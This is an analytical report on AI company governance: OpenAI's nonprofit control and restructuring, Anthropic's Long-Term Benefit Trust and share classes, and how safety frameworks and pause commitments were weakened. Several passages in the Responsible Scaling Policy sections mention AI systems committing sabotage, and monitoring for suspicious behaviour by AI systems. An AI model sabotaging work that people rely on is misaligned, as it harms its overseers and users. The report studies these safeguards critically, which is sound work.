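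But investors got much of what they wanted. OpenAI removed the caps on their returns and gave them ordinary shares, which makes it far easier for the company to list on a stock exchange. The states insisted that the nonprofit keep control, but control may have been worth less to investors than the removal of the caps. No one can know whether the same pressure would have preserved both the caps and the nonprofit's control.

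Critics mainly object that the Foundation's control over the company means little when the same people sit on both boards. According to the *OpenAI Report Card*, nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. Two of the nine, both from banking and finance, joined in July 2026. A majority requires six votes, so if Kolter and Christiano wanted the Foundation to overrule the company, they would have to persuade four colleagues to vote against a board they also serve on.

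Shared directors are common when one organisation owns another, and they can help the parent control its subsidiary. The California memorandum also requires those on both boards to take yearly training on their duties to the mission. The arrangement is a problem here because the Foundation is supposed to protect the public when the public's interests differ from those of the company's investors. To do that, the shared directors would have to reverse a decision they had probably helped to make. Some may also have a personal stake in the outcome. The *OpenAI Report Card* cites a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras and reports that Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo all held shares in Cerebras.

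The review's objection that OpenAI dropped the word "safety" from its mission statement during the restructuring is less convincing. The memorandum ties the company to the mission in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, which the restructuring left unchanged, and the Delaware Department of Justice describes that mission as including the safe development of AGI. The shorter wording does not remove the legal duty, though it may be a sign of OpenAI's priorities.

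More independent directors would not fully solve the problem, because the Foundation's own wealth depends on the company. At the October 2025 valuation, a safety decision that cut OpenAI's value by a tenth would have cost the Foundation about $13 billion in charitable funds. The foundations that came out of Blue Cross of California could sell their WellPoint shares and diversify. The OpenAI Foundation could likewise sell its ordinary shares while keeping the Class N shares that give it control. Its directors would then have less reason to worry about the share price when deciding whether to stop a model.

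The evidence so far suggests that the states preserved the Foundation's legal power over the company but could not make the Foundation's directors willing to use it. The Foundation could provide better evidence of its control by publishing, after a suitable delay, each case in which its committee required a change or refused a release. Employees and legislators would learn more from even one decision that managers had opposed than from another board appointment.

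## Whether owners and directors can resist investors

Two state attorneys general can enforce the OpenAI Foundation's promise to put the public first. Most companies that make such a promise have no comparable outside enforcer, so it depends on whoever holds the voting shares and sits on the board. These people need the legal right to refuse investors and a company that can survive the response from investors, staff and suppliers. The boards of OpenAI and the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's had the right to decide, but could not withstand the consequences of using it.

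### What a public benefit corporation must do

A Delaware public benefit corporation names a specific benefit to the public in its certificate of incorporation. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, its directors must balance that benefit against shareholders' financial interests and the interests of people the company materially affects. The law does not rank the three or specify how much profit a company should give up.

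Courts have little room to second-guess how directors of a public benefit corporation balance profit against other interests. Directors meet their duty if their decision is informed and disinterested, unless "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve" it. Owning shares does not by itself create a conflict of interest. A director with a large shareholding can decide that releasing a profitable model serves the public, and a director who decides the opposite is equally protected. The corporate form therefore protects directors who want to keep a pledge but puts little pressure on those who don't.

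Customers and the public cannot enforce the balance, because directors owe them no legal duty. Only shareholders can sue, and together they must hold at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. In a private company worth $500 billion, 2% is $10 billion, which few people besides founders and major investors own. A stock market listing would lower the requirement to $2 million, which a pension fund or a group of employees could meet. But most shareholders have no financial reason to sue a company for putting too much weight on profit.

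The company must also report to shareholders on its public benefit at least every two years. It does not have to publish the report, and the board chooses the standards for measuring progress.

It has become easier for a Delaware company to stop being a public benefit corporation. When the General Assembly created the form in 2013, it required approval from two-thirds of the shares for an exit, but it repealed that rule in 2020. A company can now leave through an ordinary amendment to its certificate, which normally takes a proposal from the board and a majority of the voting shares. A certificate can set a higher threshold, so an assessor should check for one.

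Elon Musk's AI company xAI, now part of SpaceX, incorporated in Nevada in March 2023 under a similar form, the benefit corporation. In August 2025 CNBC reported, from state records, that xAI had given up this status by 9 May 2024, while Musk was suing OpenAI for putting profit ahead of its mission. xAI had not announced the change, so it took about 15 months to become widely known. The records show only a change of legal form, and xAI may have made the same decisions either way. But because keeping the status depends on shareholders' consent, it cannot restrain a controlling shareholder who wants to give it up.

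### Altman's dismissal and return

On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They were entitled to do this. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI but had no board seat and no vote.

However, the directors did not control what made OpenAI valuable. The staff knew how to build the models, while Microsoft supplied the computers and held a licence to OpenAI's technology. By Monday, Microsoft had offered to set up a new research group under Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and to hire any colleagues who followed them. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned and reinstated Altman. One of them was Ilya Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal. Late on 21 November, OpenAI announced an agreement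 for Altman to return. Of the four directors who had removed him, only Adam D'Angelo stayed on the board.

Employees had a lot of money at stake. OpenAI had been arranging for them to sell shares to outside investors at a valuation of about $86 billion, and the company's collapse would have ended the sale. This doesn't prove that they signed for the money, since many were loyal to Altman and the directors had explained very little. In the inequality at the start, staff departures make it harder for a company to break a pledge, but at OpenAI the threat of departures made it harder for the directors guarding the pledge to use their power.

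According to the employees' letter, the directors told OpenAI's executives that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". A nonprofit can reasonably choose to lose its business rather than let it do harm. But destroying OpenAI would not have stopped the research, because much of the staff could have continued it at Microsoft, whose board had no duty to put humanity first.

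It is less clear that the directors acted to protect safety. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) suggests that they acted at least partly because they thought the mission required it. However, according to OpenAI's March 2024 summary of a law firm's investigation for the company, the dismissal resulted from a loss of trust in Altman, not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. The firm also found that the directors had acted within their discretion. The episode is therefore good evidence about the board's power but weak evidence about whether a board would lose a dispute over a specific dangerous model.

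The directors did get some concessions. Altman and Brockman returned without their board seats, and Altman accepted the investigation, though he rejoined the board when it ended. A board with a prepared public explanation and a successor the staff respected might have got more.

### Ben & Jerry's and the limits of a veto

Fried and Reiter, who study corporate law at Harvard, compare OpenAI with Ben & Jerry's. When the consumer goods company Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to let independent directors control the subsidiary's board and choose their own successors. These directors could overrule Unilever to protect the brand's social mission, but Unilever kept control of operations and finance.

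Unilever and the independent directors of Ben & Jerry's settled their disagreements privately for about 20 years. In July 2021 the directors decided, over Unilever's objections, to announce that Ben & Jerry's would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and several American states sold their Unilever securities. In 2022 Unilever gave the licensee everything it needed to keep selling the ice cream permanently in Israel and the territories it controls, although the directors had wanted to end those sales.

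Fried and Reiter conclude that such guardians can harm investors and defeat their own mission at the same time. Most earlier critics had worried that guardians would give in to investors too readily. Fried and Reiter also argue that guardians at one or two AI companies would achieve little, because competitors would take the profitable opportunities those companies refused.

Their argument is based on very few cases. By their count, only three companies have ever had guardians of this kind, and one of them, Anthropic, has not had a crisis like the other two. They emphasise that Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value during the dispute, but investors were also unhappy about its failed attempt to buy GSK's consumer health business. Fried discloses having given expert evidence in a private arbitration linked to one of the disputes they analyse.

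Still, both boards failed for a similar reason, which was that they lacked the cooperation they needed. Unilever had the money and operations to get around the Ben & Jerry's directors when they objected to a contract. OpenAI's directors could remove a chief executive, but they needed hundreds of people to work for the next one. A veto over a single product release needs less cooperation because the company only has to hold the product back. But if the veto lasts, the company must still pay its bills and keep its staff.

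When a company plans a stock market listing, investors can also press for changes by offering less for the shares. Fried told Fortune (2026) that if OpenAI's structure prevented a listing at a reasonable valuation, it would not be surprising for the company to ask the attorneys general to modify their 2025 agreement.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that this form allows directors to consider the public's interests without making them answerable to the public. The founders did not think this was enough, so the company created a trust with five trustees who have no financial interest in Anthropic and gave it the right to elect some of the directors.

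Anthropic's board chose the first trustees after a year-long search. Those trustees included Paul Christiano, who now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors. They must use their powers to ensure that Anthropic responsibly balances shareholders' interests with its public benefit and the interests of the people it affects.

The trust holds a special class of stock, Class T. The trust's lawyers wrote in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) that the stock would let the trust elect one of five directors at first, then two, then three. An earlier version of Anthropic's certificate gave the trust the right to elect a third on 24 May 2027 or eight months after the board determined that the company had raised $6 billion, whichever came first. Anthropic had raised more than twice that by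 November 2024, but did not announce a trust-appointed majority until 14 April 2026.

That majority lasted only about a month. By May the board had seven seats, four of them held by the trust's appointees. One of the four, Jay Kreps, resigned that month. The trust's appointees then held three of the six filled seats, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, noted that Kreps's seat was still empty on 7 October, so the trust had left its right to a majority unused for more than four months. Kingston, a business ethics professor, answered "Kinda" to the question of whether the trust really elected most of the board.

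The trust also cannot directly stop a product launch. Anthropic's own account mentions only a right to advance notice of certain major actions, although Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) describes the trust as able to block important decisions. If the trustees objected to one of the actions requiring notice, they would have to persuade the directors or replace those they had elected. Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) reports that the company's securities filing explicitly states that the trust has no authority over daily management or strategy.

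### Who can overrule the trust

Anthropic expected the trustees to agree to most changes to the trust. But it also included "failsafe" provisions, which let a large enough supermajority of shareholders change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The required supermajority rises as the trust gains power, but Anthropic's account doesn't give the percentages.

Fried and Reiter call this a "kill switch" and think it may explain why Anthropic has avoided a crisis like OpenAI's. The switch makes the company safer for investors, but it also makes the trustees less likely to resist them, because the trustees know they could lose their power if they make too costly a decision.

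For years, outsiders could not tell how strong the trust was. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, another LessWrong post, warned that a badly designed trust agreement could leave the trustees powerless in practice even if nobody intended that. In October 2026, loops found no provision in the certificate letting shareholders overrule the trust, and inferred that the provision must be in the unpublished trust agreement. The certificate also referred to an unpublished voting agreement, which might restrict whom the trust can appoint.

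On 26 October, Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) proposes five classes of stock:

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Share in profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and co-founders | One per share | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |
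| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the total on general matters, including the election of directors the trust does not choose | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |

In its filing, Anthropic warns buyers of Class A shares that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" (quoted in Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). It also tells them that directors must weigh shareholders' financial interests against the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. These disclosures will make it hard for investors who later object to an expensive safety decision to claim they were not warned.

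Public investors therefore could not vote the trust out. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees, acting together, to overrule the trust. If so, Anthropic's insiders could override the trust by voting, much as OpenAI's staff overrode its board in 2023 by threatening to leave. Insiders may care more about the mission than outside investors do, but many also have much of their wealth in the company. Each founder holds about 240 million Class A shares, and the seven together own roughly 10% of the company. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their holdings, which reduces but doesn't remove their personal stake in the share price.

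The founders' share lapses after 90 days with fewer than three of them in their joint company. Lichtenberg reports that the trust's share does not expire. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic after enough founders leave, but thinks it is a body for good governance that focuses little on AI safety. In October its four trustees were the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a physicist who advises the government on security. They are well placed to judge whether executives are honest and competent, but to judge whether a model is too dangerous to release, they would probably need technical advice from people who do not report to those executives.

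### What Anthropic could afford to refuse

A trust-elected board would find it easier to turn down revenue if Anthropic did not need new money soon. Mowshowitz calculates from the filing that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. It also had roughly $800 billion in computing commitments, about six times its cash. Anthropic could probably delay a model for several months without asking investors for more money. But if the board stopped selling its best models for years, the company would have trouble paying for those commitments.

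Amazon and Google have influence over Anthropic even though their Class N shares carry no votes, because they supply much of its computing power, as Microsoft did for OpenAI in 2023. Anthropic would need their cooperation to renegotiate its computing commitments. A listing would also give employees a daily share price, so they would see immediately how much money a safety decision had cost them. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, also expects the planned listing to put more pressure on the company's governance.

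There is no publicly known case in which the trust removed a director or in which its appointees outvoted Anthropic's executives. So far, the trust's record mainly shows that it can choose directors when nobody powerful objects.

### Companies owned by foundations

In northern Europe, some founders give a controlling stake in their company to a foundation, which usually also supports charity. Researchers call these owners industrial foundations. They include the foundations that control the brewer Carlsberg and the drug maker Novo Nordisk. A foundation has no owners, so nobody can buy it to take over the company. This solves the problem of the hostile bidder that Shleifer and Summers described.

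*Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) compared foundation-owned companies in Denmark with other companies. The foundations were unusually stable owners, and their companies replaced managers less often, borrowed less and survived longer. Advocates of foundation ownership often quote a figure from this research that about 60% of foundation-owned companies survive for 40 years, compared with about 10% of others.

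The gap is large, but some of it could come from which companies get foundations, since founders rarely transfer a business that has already failed. Suppose that 1,000 companies start up, 400 of them last 20 years, and the founders of 40 of these survivors then transfer them to foundations. Suppose also that ownership has no effect on survival, so half of the 40 and half of the other 360 reach 40 years. The 40-year survival rate is then 50% for foundation-owned companies but about 19% for the rest (180 of 960), because the rest include the 600 that failed early. Comparing companies of the same age removes this distortion, but founders may still choose foundations for their strongest businesses.

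Many industrial foundations have charters that make the company's continuation one of their purposes, so the company's long survival is direct evidence that they kept that promise. Survival is much weaker evidence that a pledge to withhold profitable products would last, because a company can survive for a century by adapting its purpose to whatever sells.

Fried and Reiter point out that foundation-owned companies seldom face the conflict between mission and investor profit built into OpenAI and Anthropic. Bosch, which makes car parts and appliances, has a mission-driven owner but no comparable outside investors. Novo Nordisk and the chocolate maker Hershey do have outside investors, but they are controlled by bodies whose missions fit well with making money. A charity that spends its company's dividends on research or a school usually wants the company to earn more.

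A foundation that controls a company may still consider selling it. In 2002 the trust that controls Hershey and funds a school for children from poor families explored selling the company and received an offer of $12.5 billion. The trust had enough votes to refuse any bidder, but it abandoned the sale only under pressure from local protests and a lawsuit by Pennsylvania's attorney general.

The Novo Nordisk Foundation used its power to make Novo Nordisk compete harder. It holds about 77% of the company's votes but only 28% of its shares. In October 2025 it forced out the chairman and most of the independent directors because it thought they had responded too slowly to changes in the American market for weight-loss drugs. The foundation had the independence that OpenAI's directors lacked in 2023, because no investor or group of employees could stop it and it was rich enough to accept the disruption.

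## What conditions a safety pledge contains

Even directors who are free to refuse investors need to know what their company promised. An AI company's promises are mostly in its safety framework. Two frameworks can sound equally strict but require very different things, so an assessor should look for the trigger (what has to happen before the company must act), the required action, the exceptions, and the amendment rule (who can change the text, and how fast).

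In the Seoul commitments of 2024, the trigger is a risk above a threshold that the company sets itself, with input from bodies such as its home government where appropriate. The required action is to withhold the model. The text has no exception for competition, so a signatory can't excuse itself by pointing to a less careful rival. But the amendment rule is loose enough that a signatory facing an expensive pause could raise its threshold, publish its reasons and still comply.

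### Anthropic's pause commitment

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. No company had published this kind of policy before, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by the research organisation GovAI. The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter safeguards for more capable models. Anthropic defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, because it could not yet tell what models several generations away would need. The company promised that if its models became too capable for its existing safeguards, it would pause training or delay release until the safeguards caught up.

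In 2023, Anthropic could imagine loosening its restrictions only in an extreme emergency where AI would help with the defence, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. A rival merely selling a powerful model with weak safeguards would not have qualified. Anthropic would consult governments before loosening the restrictions, and would make its case publicly as far as possible.

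Version 2.0, of October 2024, extended the exception to ordinary competitors. A footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards, and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. The reasoning was that Anthropic's lower safeguards would then add little to the danger. If Anthropic used the exception, it would have to acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to regulate. The provision was close to METR's original advice.

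Anthropic also adjusted the triggers and required actions in smaller ways:

- In October 2024, Anthropic admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days after its three-month deadline and had left some standard techniques out of others. It judged the added risk minimal and extended the interval to six months.
- In March 2025, it dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below.
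- In May 2025, it excluded all sophisticated insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 security had to withstand. Until then it had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state.

Anthropic activated the ASL-3 safeguards in the same month as this last change. It argued that very few employees could steal a model and that such a theft would not much affect the dangers ASL-3 was meant to address. The argument is plausible, but the timing illustrates a general risk that a company will keep a conditional promise by loosening the requirement when the condition is met.

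Even so, the early policy changed what Anthropic did. To meet its own standard, the company built classifiers, programs that detect and block requests and answers related to chemical and biological weapons. It also applied the safeguards when it was unsure whether a model had crossed the threshold. Anthropic kept this pledge, and by its own account the burden was reasonable.

### Competitor clauses at other companies

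OpenAI's first framework, a trial version from December 2023, rated the risk each model posed with safeguards in place, from low to critical. OpenAI could release only models rated medium or below, and could continue developing only those rated high or below. The April 2025 revision replaced these ratings with required safeguards for "high" and "critical" capabilities and added a competitor clause.

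Under that clause, OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a system that has one of these capabilities but lacks comparable protections. OpenAI must first confirm rigorously that this has happened and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the adjustment and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. This last condition ties OpenAI's minimum standard to the rival that triggered the clause, so it requires little if that rival has almost no safeguards.

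Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework recommends some safeguards for the whole industry. The company's own adoption of the framework "may depend" on whether other organisations adopt similar measures. Unlike OpenAI, the company set no specific test that it must pass before reducing its safeguards.

In Meta's framework of the same month, the trigger depends on what competitors have released. The strictest category covers only models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, and Meta promised to stop developing any such model. If people could already carry out the scenario with a rival's model, Meta's would not uniquely enable it. Meta would therefore never have to invoke an exception, because the threshold moves as other companies release stronger systems.

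| Text | What lets the company do less | What it must do first |
|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Its own power to revise its thresholds | Explain the change publicly |
| Anthropic, 2023 | An extreme emergency, such as a reckless rogue state | Consult governments and make its case publicly if possible |
| Anthropic, 2024 to early 2026 | A rival at or near a threshold without equivalent safeguards | Acknowledge the risk and press for regulation |
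| OpenAI, April 2025 | A rival's release of a dangerous system without comparable safeguards | Confirm it, judge that overall risk will not meaningfully rise, announce the change and stay more protective than the rival |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Other developers' failure to adopt similar measures | No specific step |
| Meta, February 2025 | A catastrophe that is already possible without its model | No step, because the model is below the threshold |

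As with open weights, these clauses have a serious safety argument behind them, because withholding a capability that is already widely available protects almost nobody. But they also make a pledge weakest when the company has the most to gain from breaking it. When a rival is reckless, the gain from dropping a safeguard (G in the inequality at the start) rises, and the clauses allow the company to drop it.

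A company under enough pressure may rewrite a pledge that has no competitor clause, so omitting the clause does not necessarily make the pledge stronger. A clause like OpenAI's at least requires an announcement, which gives customers and legislators a definite event to react to. Someone comparing frameworks should therefore prefer a clause that requires the company to publish proof over one that takes effect automatically.

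### What version 3.0 changed

On 24 February 2026, version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaced the pause commitment with two lists. One contains the safeguards Anthropic plans to put in place whatever its rivals do. The other contains its recommendations for the whole industry, about which Anthropic wrote, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

| Capability | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
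|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic scientific training make known types of chemical or biological weapons | Keep or improve the ASL-3 protections | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams are not significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Helping expert teams make new and much worse weapons | Apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses, and advise policymakers | Make the same argument for well-funded attackers, probably with security strong enough to resist most state attacks |
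| Sabotage by AI systems that people rely on heavily | Report on the systems' abilities and behaviour, the monitoring and the risk | Make a strong argument that the systems will not commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much likelier |
| Dramatically faster AI research | Improve security, monitoring, alignment testing and misuse testing, and publish externally reviewed reports | Make a strong argument that neither outsiders, nor employees up to the chief executive, nor the AI itself will cause a catastrophe |

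Anthropic expected to meet its recommendation to the industry for known types of weapons. Its own plan differs most from that recommendation on accelerated research, where the plan is mainly a list of projects, while the recommendation sets a level of safety that a developer has to demonstrate.

Version 3.0 also added obligations. Anthropic now has to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, explaining what its models can do, which safeguards it has and why it thinks the benefits justify the remaining risk. In some circumstances, an outside reviewer must examine the report. Anthropic also has to maintain a Frontier Safety Roadmap of goals for improving its safeguards. It said it would publicly grade itself on these goals, but that they were "not hard commitments".

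Anthropic's firm promises are therefore mostly about procedure and disclosure. An outsider can check whether a report appeared on time, but would find it much harder to show that the company broke the policy by releasing a model that was too dangerous. This is because the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether the risk assessment is adequate.

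Those two have one important limit. Anthropic may conclude that AI is imposing a high risk on the world but proceed partly because rivals would impose much the same risk without Anthropic. If that argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the Risk Report. This requirement is the nearest successor to the old competitor clause, and it gives the trust a say that it does not have over ordinary product launches.

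### The case for dropping the pause

Anthropic mainly argues that the danger depends on what all developers do. If one company pauses while the others continue, it says, the least careful developers set the pace, and the company that paused loses influence and its ability to study the most advanced models. Anthropic concedes that "this situation has not yet arisen" but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

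Version 2 partly addressed this problem by letting Anthropic relax a safeguard if a rival had passed the threshold without one, or was about to. But Anthropic might reach a threshold first and find no practical way to build the required safeguard. It would then have to stop until a rival had caught up enough for the exception to apply. Anthropic gave security as an example. The research organisation RAND had judged that protection against the most capable states was not currently possible and would probably need help from the national security community.

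A pause commitment can also distort a company's judgement of its own models. If a positive test result will trigger a pause, testers have a reason to keep finding that a model falls just short of the threshold. Two weeks before version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic wrote that it was becoming harder to rule out that a model had reached its threshold for automated AI research, and that doing so required judgements "more subjective than we would like." Anthropic could also have avoided a pause by defining the missing ASL-4 safeguards loosely enough to meet them easily, but it said it had rejected this option as contrary to the spirit of the policy.

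Karnofsky recalls in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that one goal of the original policies was to make companies work urgently on safeguards by making further training depend on them. This works if a company can build the safeguard by working harder. If it can't, it either pauses for a long time or interprets the threshold in its own favor, and outsiders can easily miss such an interpretation.

GovAI accepted the argument for honesty, concluding that it was better for a company to admit its constraints than to retain commitments it would not follow. That is right for someone deciding today whether to rely on Anthropic, because a modest promise that a company intends to keep is more useful than an impressive one it expects to withdraw.

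### The case against

Honesty in 2026 does little for people who relied on the earlier text, as Anthropic's staff had encouraged them to do. In October 2023, Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger defended such policies in an essay called *RSPs are pauses done right*. Readers could reasonably conclude that the company would stop. Anthropic had kept the right to revise the policy, but that right is hard to reconcile with the idea that the policy was a commitment made in advance to pause.

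GovAI also worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding comparable measures. Anthropic had claimed credit for raising standards at other companies, pointing out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first policy in 2023. If its example had that influence, the 2026 change could presumably lower those standards. GovAI added that the new reports and roadmap, though valuable, still depend largely on what Anthropic chooses to say about itself.

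Anthropic changed the policy before it had to make an expensive pause, so nobody can know whether it would have kept the old promise. During 2026, it became clearer what Anthropic stood to lose by pausing. As Mowshowitz reads its October stock market filing, Anthropic presented AI that speeds up AI research as its core business plan and told investors that it would lose to rivals without such AI. A promise to stop at that capability would have directly conflicted with the plan Anthropic was asking the public to fund. Mowshowitz also concluded that Anthropic would not slow down on its own.

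### What is left of the pause

Two of Anthropic's commitments to delay remain in an appendix, and both depend on competitors. They apply to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic now defines as models that cross its threshold for automated AI research.

The first applies if Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If Anthropic were nine months ahead and needed a year to finish a safeguard, it would wait nine months at most, and could then release the model without the safeguard if its rivals were careless.

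The other applies if Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors with such a model, or close to one, can make strong arguments that they have contained the risk. Anthropic will then delay until its own safeguards are at least as good. This commitment does not apply if even one of those competitors cannot make such arguments.

Neither commitment applies in a close race with at least one careless competitor, which is also when pausing would put a company at the greatest disadvantage. The remaining commitments could still do some good, because a clear leader might otherwise rush, and because companies that can see each other's safeguards have a reason to keep up. Anthropic also remains free to pause in any other circumstances, and added in April that it would "strongly consider" doing so, but this statement of attitude doesn't bind it to anything.

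Anthropic also signed the Seoul commitments, which contain no such conditions. It could argue that it has revised its approach and explained why, as the Seoul text allows. A less generous reading is that Anthropic promised not to deploy a model whose risks it could not keep below its own thresholds, and should not have made that promise depend on what its rivals do. Under the Seoul text, each signatory judges its own compliance, so this disagreement is unlikely to be formally resolved.

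The amendment rule is easy to satisfy. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose a change, and the board approves it after consulting the trust, which has no veto. Anthropic must publish the new text by the day it takes effect and record the differences, but it does not have to give advance notice. It amended version 3.0 four times in less than five months. Its policy page, updated on 2 December, still listed version 3.4, from July 2026, as current.

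Some of these amendments strengthened the policy. Since April the trust has been able to demand an outside review of a Risk Report, and it must approve the reviewers. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Mowshowitz noted that the trust had not demanded a review of the August report and thought it should demand one next time.

Another amendment weakened a check inside the company. In version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic promised to show the unredacted report to all staff with regular clearance, who could object if the public version hid something important. Version 3.4 (2026) requires that at least 200 employees see the unredacted report, and the rest see one with minimal redactions. Anthropic cited its growth and the sensitivity of some information, which are ordinary reasons for secrecy, but the change leaves fewer people able to notice an omission.

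### The threshold that Anthropic met in November 2026

On 10 November 2026, nine months after dropping its pause commitment, Anthropic amended its stock market filing to state that it had met the threshold for AI-accelerated progress. Of its thresholds, this one has the largest gap between what the company plans to do itself and what it recommends for the industry. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

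The trigger had changed since February. Under version 3.0, it was met if a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Under version 3.4, it is met if Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the company can "observe or expect" a doubling in the pace of progress that plausibly comes in large part from automated research. The doubled pace must exceed both the pace Anthropic would expect without much help from AI and the fastest sustained pace it has seen without such help, and the trend must seem likely to lead to still greater acceleration.

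In an example in the policy, a year of normal progress brings a threefold increase in computing power and a threefold improvement in algorithms, or a ninefold gain overall. Twice the pace means two years' gains in one year, and because the gains multiply, that is

$$9 \times 9 = 81$$

Under the July amendment, the threshold would also no longer be met if AI tools doubled the pace of progress compared with what people could do alone, but overall progress stayed steady because other sources of progress had slowed. Anthropic reasoned that steady progress would not be good evidence of the start of runaway acceleration, which it wanted to detect. That reasoning is defensible, but the amendment narrowed the trigger four months before the company met it.

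### What METR found

METR had already criticised Anthropic's reasoning about this threshold. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covered the first such report, in February, said that the report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low.

In its August report, Anthropic again concluded that it had not met the threshold, though SiliconANGLE quoted the company as "less confident in this assessment" than before. The public version put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version METR read was less definite. In that version, Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under two and thought it was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall."

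METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, the date the August report covered. METR calculated from the private report's figures that one indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and it considered the public wording an understatement.

"Less than a factor of 2" was literally true of the central estimate. In the policy's example, an acceleration of 1.97 would turn the normal ninefold gain into a 76-fold one, compared with 81-fold at the threshold:

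$$9^{1.97} \approx 76$$

That difference is tiny compared with the uncertainty. METR's separate estimate for October was also about double, but *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives its range as roughly 1.3 to 3. In the same example, that range means a gain of between 17-fold and 729-fold. A reader of the public report would have learned that Anthropic was below the line, but not that the company thought it might be above it. On this point, the August report was not as "direct, candid, and informative" as the policy promises.

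The omission probably did not conceal an immediate danger. METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the company had not crossed the threshold by then. By November opinion had shifted. Mowshowitz quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who concluded from METR's assessment and the text of Anthropic's policy that the company had already crossed the threshold.

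Outsiders cannot settle the matter. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Anthropic's own determination is even harder to check, because it rests on the company's overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models. The day before the filing, Anthropic published an assessment of its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, which it did not believe had met the threshold. Zinner points out that the two statements are compatible, since the assessment covers a single model and the determination concerns the direction of the company's research.

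Anthropic deserves some credit for acting on a forecast. A company that waited for test results to confirm that research had sped up would always respond late, because the faster research would already have happened. Anthropic also gave up little by acting early, because version 3.4 did not require it to stop anything.

### What the threshold required

Under version 3.4, meeting the threshold commits Anthropic to the following:

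- completing ambitious research projects on security against the best-resourced attackers
- keeping central logs of all critical AI development work and using AI to search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or AI systems
- testing its models' alignment systematically, partly by examining their internal workings
- finding ways around its own misuse safeguards better than the outside participants in its bug bounty programmes, who are paid to look for them
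- reporting on all this, with review by at least one independent expert

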